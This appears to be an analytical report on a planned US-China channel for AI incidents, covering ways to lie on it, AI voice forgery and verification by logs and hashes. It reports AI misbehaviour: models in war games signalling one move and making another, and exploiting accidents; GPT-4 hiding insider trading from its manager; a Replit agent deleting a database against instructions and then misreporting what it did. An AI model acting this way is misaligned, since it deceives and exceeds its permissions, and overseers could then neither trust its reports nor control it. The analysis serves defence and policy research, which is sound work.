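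Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

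Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control, and says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". It does not mention the incident channel. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were among the strains on the relationship. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) says the two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit.

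### What the governments have not settled

In mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Staffing is difficult because the officials who understand advanced models rarely have power over them. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing such models, but it cannot give companies orders. Bessent has the president's backing but only a small staff, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The Chinese government has many interested ministries but no body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced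 systems.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, two researchers at the think tank IAPS, proposes that the State Department run the American end with CAISI's help. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The paper predates the September agreement, and neither government has said it will adopt the proposal.

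They also suggest defining an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. That definition would probably exclude some events that a government would want to hear about. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, so nobody's life was in danger. Beijing would surely have wanted a call if the service had belonged to the Chinese government.

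A vague threshold makes it easier for a government to keep quiet, because it can later say the incident didn't seem serious enough to report. "Serious incident" could become as open to interpretation as "offensive weapons" was in 1962.

### Five ways to misuse it

Commentary on the channel mostly concerns honest misunderstanding. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks distrust could slow cooperation. Neither warning is about deliberate lying, so the scenarios below are inferences from the earlier cases of deception and from the little that is public about the channel. All the messages in them are invented.

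#### "We have stopped it"

Suppose a company's model copies itself onto outside computers, and the rival government notices and asks about it. The company's home government replies, "We shut the system down at four this morning, and no copies remain." In fact, engineers have moved it to another data centre and are still training it.

The purpose of this false reassurance would be to gain time. The sender might fear that the rival would otherwise impose sanctions, cut network connections or even attack the data centre. If the two governments had agreed to pause a risky kind of training, the sender would also get ahead while the other kept its word. This is the scenario most like Khrushchev's assurances of September 1962.

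A careful official could mislead the other government without lying outright. Engineers can save a half-trained model and resume training later, so "Training at the northern site has stopped" could be true even if the work has moved south or will restart the next day.

If the rival found out, it would stop believing the sender's reassurances, including a true one in a later emergency. The sender would also have kept a model running that might really be out of control, a risk Khrushchev did not face because his missiles would stay where he put them.

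Governments may have more to lie about if the channel grows. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested that the two countries might also notify each other of major training runs, much as a 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow covered planned missile launches. Each side would find the other's notices hard to check.

#### "It was an accident"

A military hacking unit breaks into the computers of a foreign port to learn how to disable them. When the port's engineers notice, the attacker's government sends an alert: "A model that one of our companies was testing has escaped its controls and entered your network. We are trying to stop it. The government had no part in this."

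The aim is to avoid retaliation, and perhaps to keep the victim cooperative while the unit finishes its work. The story would have sounded absurd ten years ago, but it is more believable now that OpenAI has disclosed an incident much like it.

A rough calculation shows how well such an excuse might work. Suppose that one in five intrusions of this kind is a real accident, and that governments send this message after half of their accidents, because they are sometimes embarrassed or unaware, and after a fifth of their deliberate attacks. A victim who receives the message should then raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to about 38%, which is far from proof but might be enough to delay a counterattack. If attackers always sent the message, receiving it would lower the estimate to about 11%, so the excuse works only while governments seldom abuse it.

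The message also has drawbacks for the sender even if the victim believes it. The sender has admitted that it cannot control its own companies, and the victim will probably ask for records of what the model did. An American company might publicly deny that the model was its own, though a Chinese company would probably find it harder to contradict its government.

Karson and Koh want to keep attribution, the question of who was behind an attack, out of the channel. They have a good reason, since arguments over blame could quickly ruin a line meant for technical warnings. But the rule would also help this liar, because the victim could not use the channel to ask the most important question, which is who attacked it.

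#### "Ours has gone wrong, and yours may be next"

A false alert reports an invented incident or misdescribes a real one. The sender might write, "One of our models has learned to break into a control system that your power companies also use. Disconnect it until we know more." The sender's intelligence officers would then watch which stations went offline, how quickly, and who gave the order.

A government could tell a more ambitious lie, claiming that a new training method had produced a model that hides its abilities from its testers, and urge the rival to suspend its own work on the method. The gain could be large if the rival believed it. But the rival would be suspicious of a competitor who wanted it to slow down, and its experts would ask for technical evidence that is hard to invent. Western ministers rejected Shoigu's "dirty bomb" claim within a day of his calls in 2022. Asking the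 rival to disconnect some equipment for an afternoon seems more likely to succeed because it is a much smaller request.

Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. A government that sent a false alert would therefore have to admit to a failure that never happened, and if the message leaked, it might have to explain itself to foreign investors or its own citizens. An alarming alert could also lead the receiver to raise its military readiness, which the sender presumably would not want.

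#### "How did you contain yours?"

After one government sends a real alert, the other could reply, "We have seen similar behaviour in one of our models. How large was yours, how did you detect the problem, and how long did it take to regain control?" The answers would help the second government prevent accidents, but it would also learn how advanced the sender's models are and how well the sender can monitor them.

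Under the test for deliberate deception, asking a question to gather intelligence is not a lie, even if the government hides its reason for asking. The question becomes a lie if the government invented the "similar behaviour". Former American officials have openly recommended that Washington learn from the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that talks offer valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn similar things about the United States.

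This seems the most likely of the five misuses. It takes almost no effort, the asker can always claim to be asking for safety reasons, and only a leak of the real purpose would expose it. The damage is modest, but the receiver may start giving vague answers to everyone, including people who need precise ones. The receiver could also lie, claiming to have weaker models or better safeguards than it does.

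#### An incident staged by someone else

In the last scenario, neither Washington nor Beijing intends to deceive. A third country's intelligence service steals access to a Chinese company's model and uses it to attack American hospitals, leaving traces that lead back to the company. Washington asks Beijing about the attack. Beijing checks with the company, which has noticed nothing, and answers that no Chinese system is involved. Beijing believes this, but it is false and looks to Washington like a lie.

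The third country might want to set the two governments against each other, or to slow both their AI industries. It does not use the channel, so it would lose nothing if the channel collapsed. Its main risk is that investigators trace the theft to it. It might also try to forge a message on the channel, perhaps with an imitated voice, or rely on a model that misleads its own operators.

A government could also lie about a third country's AI. Ruhl imagines China learning that another state's AI system has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, leaving only minutes to act. If the channel allowed such reports, either government could send a false one to turn the other against a country it disliked.

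### Why software is harder to check than missiles

In 1962 American photographs of launch sites in Cuba showed that the Soviet assurances were false. But a data centre looks much the same in a satellite photograph whether its computers are training a dangerous model, training a harmless one or serving customers. Soviet crews also needed weeks to move missiles across Cuba, whereas someone can copy a finished model onto a few disk drives.

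An attack leaves traces on the victim's own machines, which the victim can examine if the other government says the attack was an accident. The traces may show what the intruder did but not whether anyone in that government ordered it. A government has far less to examine when it is told that a model has stopped running.

The sender may not know the truth either. Khrushchev knew about his missiles because he had ordered them, but his ambassador did not know about them. With AI, even a country's leader may not know, because private companies build most of the leading models and know more about them than their governments do. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publication of its findings. There are exceptions, such as the American nuclear weapons laboratories that have tested Anthropic's models in secret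 since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

A company that wanted to avoid punishment could tell its government that it had contained a model when it had not. If the government believed this and passed it on, it would unknowingly mislead the other government. A leader could also choose not to ask too many questions so that he could believe what he told the other side. Whether that amounts to lying depends on how much he suspected, which historians would struggle to prove.

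Honest mistakes are at least as likely as lies. Engineers may believe they have deleted every copy of a model and be wrong. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, and that the resulting poor visibility could cause confusion abroad.

All this reduces the expected loss from lying. In the earlier example, a lie that the receiver discovered at once had to gain more than 9 units to be worth telling. If discovery takes a year, the loss is worth only about 2.5 units today. If the receiver is also only 50% likely to call it a lie rather than a mistake, the expected loss falls to about 1.3. These numbers are illustrative, but a false statement about software is likely to take longer to expose than one about missiles and to be easier to excuse.

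The US government may find it harder to conceal a lie than the Soviet government did. Soviet leaders could hide a plan from nearly all their own officials, but hundreds of employees, many journalists and several competitors could expose a false statement about a large American laboratory. OpenAI itself disclosed the Australian incident.

### The case for having a channel anyway

Supporters of the channel do not generally claim that the two governments trust each other. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. An analyst quoted in China Daily points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risks while competing fiercely. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that mistrust between the two governments could easily lead one of them to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

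In Ruhl's example, an American autonomous vehicle in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the vehicle's behavior is unintended. If the US military couldn't do so quickly, Chinese commanders would have to judge American intentions from the vehicle's movements. They might doubt a message, but it would give them one more reason to wait before firing.

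In the port example, if the victim of the intrusion hears nothing, it should lower its estimate of the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 20% to about 14%. An innocent government therefore has a reason to explain itself, even though its rival knows that guilty governments sometimes make excuses.

In 1950 Beijing warned, indirectly but truthfully, that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, with calamitous results. A better line of communication might not have persuaded the Americans, but they would have had to consider a direct answer.

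Karson and Koh add that their proposed channel would be cheap and voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. A government could ignore any message it found suspicious. Abolishing the channel would also do little to prevent lying, because a government can already tell a false story through an ambassador or by telephone.

The case for the channel is strongest for alerts that the receiver can check. If Beijing warns of a flaw in a widely used program, American engineers can look for the flaw, so it hardly matters whether they trust Beijing. A false alert of this kind wastes some time and may reveal how the receiver responds. But a government that sends a reassurance is asking the other to stop looking. The channel can therefore be useful between governments that distrust each other if it carries mainly warnings, but its value depends much more on verification if it carries mainly reassurances.

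A dedicated line could make deception easier in one respect. Officials would expect messages on it to be urgent and technically sound, so they might act on a false one before anyone had examined it. They would probably take longer to consider a strange claim from an ambassador, and be more sceptical of it.

### Will anyone answer?

The United States and China already have several emergency lines. They set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing rarely uses such links during a crisis.

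| Year | Crisis | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin, the Chinese leader, refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages and then ignored them |
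| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US military shot down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refused Austin's call |

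Karson and Koh say that calls on the presidential hotline in 2001 went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland describe a 12-hour delay in answering the ambassador. Both accounts may be right, since they could refer to different calls. Karson and Koh also note that calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, which would make it nearly useless in a fast-moving AI incident even if Beijing wanted to talk.

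Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take risks near China. Some Chinese strategists regard a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by calming it too soon. Junior officials also avoid speaking to foreigners until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. If the AI incident channel works the same way, an American who calls about a runaway model may reach someone who is not allowed to say anything.

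On this record, an unanswered alert is a more likely failure than a lie. But Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, so the public list may leave out successful calls. Most of the known failures also followed something that had angered Beijing or that it wanted to protest, whereas it would be in China's interest to hear a warning about a dangerous American model. The 2020 call suggests that Chinese officials do pick up when they fear that the United States is about to act.

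That call also shows how much a crisis line may depend on an unsupported promise. According to Ruhl, Milley allegedly told his counterpart that an attack was "not going to be a surprise" because he would call first. His counterpart had little way to check this, and no attack came.

A government can also mislead by staying silent. Once two governments have agreed to report serious incidents, each may take silence to mean that nothing serious has happened. A government that hides an incident then benefits from the channel without sending a false message. Under the test, this is concealment, not a lie. The receiver may not be able to tell whether the other government is hiding an incident, is unaware of it, or has not yet given its office permission to report it.

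A government also loses less by ruining a channel that might lapse anyway. If the line in the earlier example had a one in ten chance each month of lapsing for an unrelated reason, such as a dispute over Taiwan or chips, its future would be worth about 4.3 units instead of 9, and the gain needed to make a lie worthwhile would fall by more than half. The Geneva talks ended after one meeting, so neither government has much reason yet to expect the new channel to last.

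## Can AI be used to forge or distort messages in a crisis?

Someone has already used AI to impersonate the American secretary of state to three foreign ministers, although there is no known case of a forged message from a leader during a nuclear crisis. AI could also distort genuine messages if officials send a statement that a model drafted badly, or pass on a model's false account of an accident because they believe it.

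### Posing as an official

In mid-June 2025 an unknown person opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impersonator used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. CBS News obtained a State Department cable with these details and described it in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

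The State Department saw no direct cyber threat to itself from an AI impersonation of Marco Rubio, but it worried that outsiders might give away information, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. In a crisis, a foreign minister who believed the fake voice could do more harm by acting on what he heard than by giving away information.

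The FBI traces similar impersonations of White House, cabinet and congressional figures back to 2023. According to *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an alert from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the impersonators start with a text or an AI-generated voice message about a subject the target knows well. Almost at once they ask to move to an encrypted app, where they may discuss relations between two countries, ask about trade and security negotiations, or offer a meeting with the president. Some ask for an introduction to one of the target's associates. Bolshakov met Robert Kennedy through a mutual friend, and an impersonator who gets the same kind of introduction starts with some of the trust a real go-between would have.

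Most documented cases of successful AI forgery are thefts. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped steal US$3.8 million from a victim. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer and his family on suspicion of cloning the voices of judges, governors and presidential staff to extort money (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026).

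The bank fraud in IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) is the closest case to a back channel. The swindlers posed as the chief executive on WhatsApp and cloned the lawyer's voice, and the bank, Fideuram, transferred $108 million. A forger could similarly imitate both a leader and his go-between, so that each seemed to confirm the other.

### Why personal phones are more exposed

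A hotline message comes from a known terminal and uses keys that both governments maintain, while a message on a phone app comes from an account whose owner chose the display name. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the conversation, but it doesn't prove that an account named "Marco Rubio" belongs to him.

An intruder may be able to take over a real account instead of creating a fake one. In early 2026 attackers posing as Signal's support staff asked German politicians, officials and journalists for a code and PIN. Anyone who supplied them lost control of the account, and the attackers could then see its contacts and read incoming messages. The victims included a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reports digital evidence of Russian involvement. That June the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying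 to steal the recovery keys for high-risk users' Signal backups (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). A forger who obtained old messages this way could imitate how a go-between writes and mention what he and his contact last discussed.

The secrecy of a back channel makes forgeries harder to detect. The FBI advises finding the supposed sender's number independently and calling it, but a go-between who has promised discretion may be reluctant to do that and won't ask the embassy. A request for secrecy, which might alarm a bank clerk, is normal in a back channel. Even a denial from the other side's foreign ministry would prove little, because the ministry might not know about a genuine message or might have orders to disown it.

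Meeting in person is still a good defence. Anyone who wanted to impersonate Bolshakov in 1962 would have had to fool Robert Kennedy, who had met him dozens of times. But meeting in person is slow, and leaders often use back channels because they are in a hurry.

A forgery can succeed if the receiver acts before discovering that it is fake. Dong (2026), in *Beyond Accusation*, points out that someone can make a realistic video in minutes, while a professional forensic check takes days or weeks. Dong, who works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants Washington and Beijing to use their crisis lines to consult for a few hours before responding to such material. The proposal concerns public videos, but it would work at least as well for a private message, since the receiver could ask whether the other government had sent it.

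### The proposals in "Securing the Signal"

Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines four ways in which crisis communications can fail, two of them diplomatic. The first case is the line that American and Russian forces used to avoid clashes in Syria. Steins writes that Russia began to issue vague threats on the line, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. In this account, Russia eventually warned the Americans to leave a position, misread their refusal and attacked, and its side suffered dozens of casualties. James Mattis, then the US defense secretary, gave the Senate a different account in 2018, saying that Russian commanders had assured the Americans that the attackers were not their people. If he was right, the line carried a false statement as well as a threat. The second case is China's position that better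 crisis communication should wait until broader security conditions improve.

The technical cases are impersonation with AI and attacks that disable the equipment, by hacking or with an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that damages electronics). Steins treats these separately, but an attacker could combine them. Leaders who lost their official link might turn to their phones, where forgery is easier.

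The report's example of impersonation may not have involved AI. In 2022 the mayor of Berlin took a video call from a hoaxer posing as the mayor of Kyiv. German journalists later found that the images matched a real interview with the mayor of Kyiv, so the hoaxer may have re-edited old footage without using AI.

Against impersonation, Steins recommends that the device at each end should check the sender's body before it transmits a message. He compares four methods:

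| Check | Security | Ease of use between states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Retina or iris scan | High | Medium | Low |
| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low |
| Facial recognition | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Steins gives no test results to support these ratings, so they are best read as informed opinion. The low ratings for voiceprints make sense because impersonators have learned to copy voices. Fingerprints look like the best compromise, but the receiver would see only a notice from the sender's equipment that the print had matched, and would have to trust whoever ran that equipment. Steins acknowledges that governments may find mutual checks intrusive and worry about privacy. A leader might reasonably refuse to give a rival's engineers access to his iris scan.

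Steins also suggests preset codes for standard messages such as "No launch detected". These would reduce misunderstanding but, like the biometric checks, would not show that a message was true.

### When a model advises or drafts

A model can also change a message before it leaves the sender's government. Suppose an official wants to tell the other side, "We have seen no sign that any copy is still running." A model asked to shorten this might write, "No copy is still running." If the official signs it without noticing the change, the principal has not deliberately deceived anyone, but the receiver has a firm assurance that nobody meant to give.

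Most research on how models behave in a crisis comes from games. Meta's Cicero, an early landmark, reached human-level play in 2022 in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. It combined a language model with a separate program for strategic planning and is now mainly of historical interest.

#### Payne's simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what it announced it would do) and an action (what it did). Both came from a ladder of 30 options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, so Payne could measure the gap between them.

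Signals and actions matched about 70% of the time. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. Claude's rate depended heavily on the stakes. On Payne's scale, which was not shown to the models, 450 is the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Severity of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More severe than its signal |
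|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Sobel's theory predicts similar behavior from an enemy, who tells the truth about small matters and lies about large ones. Claude's opponents could see its record but still failed to adapt.

There are two reasons to be careful about calling it deception. First, both players committed to their moves before seeing each other's signals, so a false signal could not mislead anyone about the current turn. It could only affect what the opponent expected later. The Kennedys, by contrast, still had time to decide whether to act on Dobrynin's assurance when he gave it. Second, Payne quotes a passage in which he thinks Claude acknowledged its strategy, but in that passage Claude explains why it was escalating and does not mention the signal.

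The game also had an accident rule, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. In Payne's best-known example of a betrayal, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then struck. On the last turn it signalled and chose a nuclear campaign rated 725, but the accident rule raised the result to 1,000. If Payne's match rates include such results, some of the apparent deceptions were accidents. The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from this rule, and that the games ended before either side could explain. Payne also reports both accidents, but the critique argues that he gives them too little weight.

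How the models handled accidents bears directly on the AI incident channel. Only the player who suffered an accident knew that it was one. The models could have reassured their opponents, but in some cases they looked for an advantage instead. Claude reasoned that its own unannounced accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it.

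#### Other games and newer models

Payne's rules rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One of the two leaders also had a description that emphasized cunning and unpredictability. Payne replies that the models played both leaders and behaved very differently, so the game's setup cannot fully explain their behavior.

The instructions given to AI models may explain much of whether they escalate. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes its own war game, in which the models were expected to escalate but kept finding ways out, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when that side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. In Payne's tournament, 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use.

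Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, tested 15 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 54 matches of a strategy game with hidden information. The models could send each other free messages, and their instructions did not tell them to bluff. When a model built a missile silo, its message that turn mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time. In 36% of cases the message was bland, along the lines of "peaceful development continues". Models announced 41% of their tank production, so they seem to have been quieter about silos in particular. But Ricci sorted the messages by keyword, which cannot distinguish concealment from a lie, and the sample was small and unbalanced.

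In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, the amount needed for a bomb, and demanded a draw. GLM 5.2 found the threat credible and accepted. Ricci counts this as the only time a message deterred an opponent, but by his own figures DeepSeek had 24 units. The bluff was small, because DeepSeek would probably have had the 25th unit a turn later.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models played a repeated game in which each side had reason to fear the other's first strike. Communication reduced the cases in which both attacked at once, and the wars that remained were mostly one-sided. Messages may have made some of the victims less wary, or they may have just prevented the more avoidable wars.

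None of these studies repeats Payne's game exactly, but together they suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. The same is true when a model only gives advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that some models recommend a strike much less often when they reason in Japanese.

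#### What a game can tell a government

Such games are useful for finding out what a model might do if officials let it draft messages unsupervised. The clearest warning is that GPT-5.2 became far more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline, which raised its win rate from 0% in games without a deadline to 75% in games with one. An agency that tested a model only in calm exercises could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

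The games cannot show how often governments would lie. In a real government, officials would read the draft, and a leader would decide whether to send it, knowing he would have to live with the consequences, which a model in a game does not. Kennedy and Khrushchev both offered concessions in October 1962, while no model in Payne's tournament ever chose even the smallest one. That makes these models a poor guide to how frightened people settle a crisis, and it might also be a good reason not to let them write messages between leaders.

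### When the model's own report is wrong

Engineers who investigate a serious AI incident will probably use AI to search the records and summarise what happened. They may also rely on the faulty system's own reports. If the summary or the reports are wrong, the engineers may pass the error to their company, which could pass it to the government and then to a rival government over the AI incident channel, even if everyone involved is honest.

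AI models have misreported their work. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for an invented company. It often traded on a forbidden inside tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

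Some false reports are errors. In Ricci's matches, about 3% of moves failed because a model had lost track of the board and, for instance, gave orders to units that did not exist. A true report can also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2 described its final strike in Payne's game as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that the accident rule turned it into all-out war. A government that had repeated this description to its enemy would have made a disastrous mistake without intending to deceive.

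Officials who unknowingly pass on a model's false report resemble Dobrynin in 1962, except that their leader may not know the truth either. Kargil is a closer parallel, if Sharif learned too late what his army was doing. Under the test for deliberate deception, the officials' message is an honest mistake, regardless of why the model's report was false.

The receiver can be misled just as badly. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a runaway model is under control, and that the other government honestly relays whatever its monitoring system reports. The system always reports success when the model is under control, but also reports success in 10% of failures. A reassuring message should then raise the receiver's confidence to about 96%. If the system instead reports success in 30% of failures, the receiver's confidence should rise to only about 89%, below the 91% that the cautious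 receiver in the earlier example needed before relying on an assurance. The receiver would then have good reason to doubt the message even if it trusted the other government completely.

Questioning sincere officials would not help much. Asking for more evidence might even make things worse if the same AI system wrote the logs, the summary and the answers to follow-up questions, because all three may repeat one error and readers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

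## What verification could protect an AI crisis channel?

Verification could catch some lies on the AI incident channel, but at present it would catch most of them too late to help in a fast crisis. The United States and China were still planning the channel in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, so they have time to build checks into it.

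Suppose parts of a country's power grid begin to fail, and a rival government sends this alert: "An AI agent run by one of our companies has escaped its controls and is attacking your grid. Our military is not involved, and we are trying to stop the agent." The government receiving it needs to know whether the rival government sent the alert, whether the alert is true, and what it can safely do before it finds out.

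The sender's identity is the easiest of these to check. The sending office can sign each message with a secret digital key, and the receiver can check the signature within seconds using a matching public key. This exposes no secrets, and banks and software companies already do it. The receiver can also call back on a different line in case an intruder has taken over the sender's terminal. Biometric checks on the sender would also guard against this. But a genuine official can sign a false alert, so the receiver still has to check whether the alert is true, which is harder.

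### How much a check can tell the receiver

Suppose the receiver initially thinks the alert is 60% likely to be true. If a government hiding a military attack would send the same alert, the alert is no evidence either way, and the receiver should still put that likelihood at 60%.

Suppose the receiver has a check that confirms 80% of true reports but also 10% of false ones. In 100 cases like this one, 60 reports would be true and 40 false. The check would confirm 48 of the true reports and four of the false ones. About 92% of the reports that pass (48 of 52) would therefore be true, compared with 25% of those that fail (12 of 48).

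| What the receiver has | Chance that the alert is true |
|---|---|
| The alert alone | 60% |
| One check passed | 92% |
| One check failed | 25% |
| Two independent checks passed | 99% |
| One passed and one failed | 73% |
| Two independent checks failed | 7% |
| One check passed, but half of all liars could pass it | 71% |

Passing one check is barely enough for the cautious receiver in the earlier example, who needed to be 91% sure. A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's, but it adds almost nothing if both use the same log file.

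The last row is the most worrying. A government that planned to disguise an attack as an accident could run it through a real company, give the agent an innocent-looking task and keep neat records. It can prepare best for checks it knows about, and it will know about any check that needs its cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that governments keep parts of their tests secret for this reason.

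### Records from the sender's computers

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns slower problems than an attack on a grid. In the RAND-led paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check computing work that occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas a runaway agent might need only a few chips for an afternoon. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. They say only "maybe" for an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies after the same effort.

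The sender's most obvious evidence is a log of the agent's actions, including the task it received, the account that ran it and the time of each step. If the company's server signs every entry and an outside service time-stamps it, nobody can rewrite the log later without leaving a mismatch. This could expose a government that made up its accident story after the blackout, but not one that put false entries in the log from the start.

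A cryptographic commitment makes a log harder to fabricate. The company's computers turn each batch of data into a short string, or hash, which changes if anyone alters the data. At first the receiver gets only the hash, and cannot work out the data from it. In a crisis, the sender hands over the original records, and the receiver hashes them again and compares the results with the hashes received earlier.

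In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a device that would send a foreign verifier hashes of all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let the owner confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Both sides could record when each hash arrives, so neither would have to trust the other's clock. The device would also scrub details that could carry a hidden message, such as the exact timing of data packets. It is still a design, but the researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

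The verifier could check a random sample of records. By one calculation, sampling 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one in a thousand. Sampling suits a long training run better than a short attack. If only one record in a million came from the agent attacking the grid, the same sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including that record. The receiver would do better to ask for every record from the minutes when the grid failed.

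A commitment covers only the data centres that the two governments agreed to monitor, and a military unit would presumably attack from somewhere else. Commitments could still help to catch an improvised lie. If the sender blamed an agent at a monitored company, any records of the attack that the sender then produced would not match the company's earlier hashes. But a sender that had planned the lie could blame an agent on an unmonitored machine.

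The owner also has to keep the original data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. They list deleting the data after perhaps a few days as a way to protect privacy, but an investigation might begin after the data is gone.

AI chips could keep records of their own work. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each result naming the model, code and data used to produce it. If the chips certified everything they did, a government could not convincingly claim to have stopped a model that was still running on them. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version of these certificates already exists, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used related features for confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

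They doubt, however, that current chips could resist a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high security certification. Washington and Beijing would also be reluctant to trust chips designed by each other's companies, and replacing millions of insecure chips would be very expensive.

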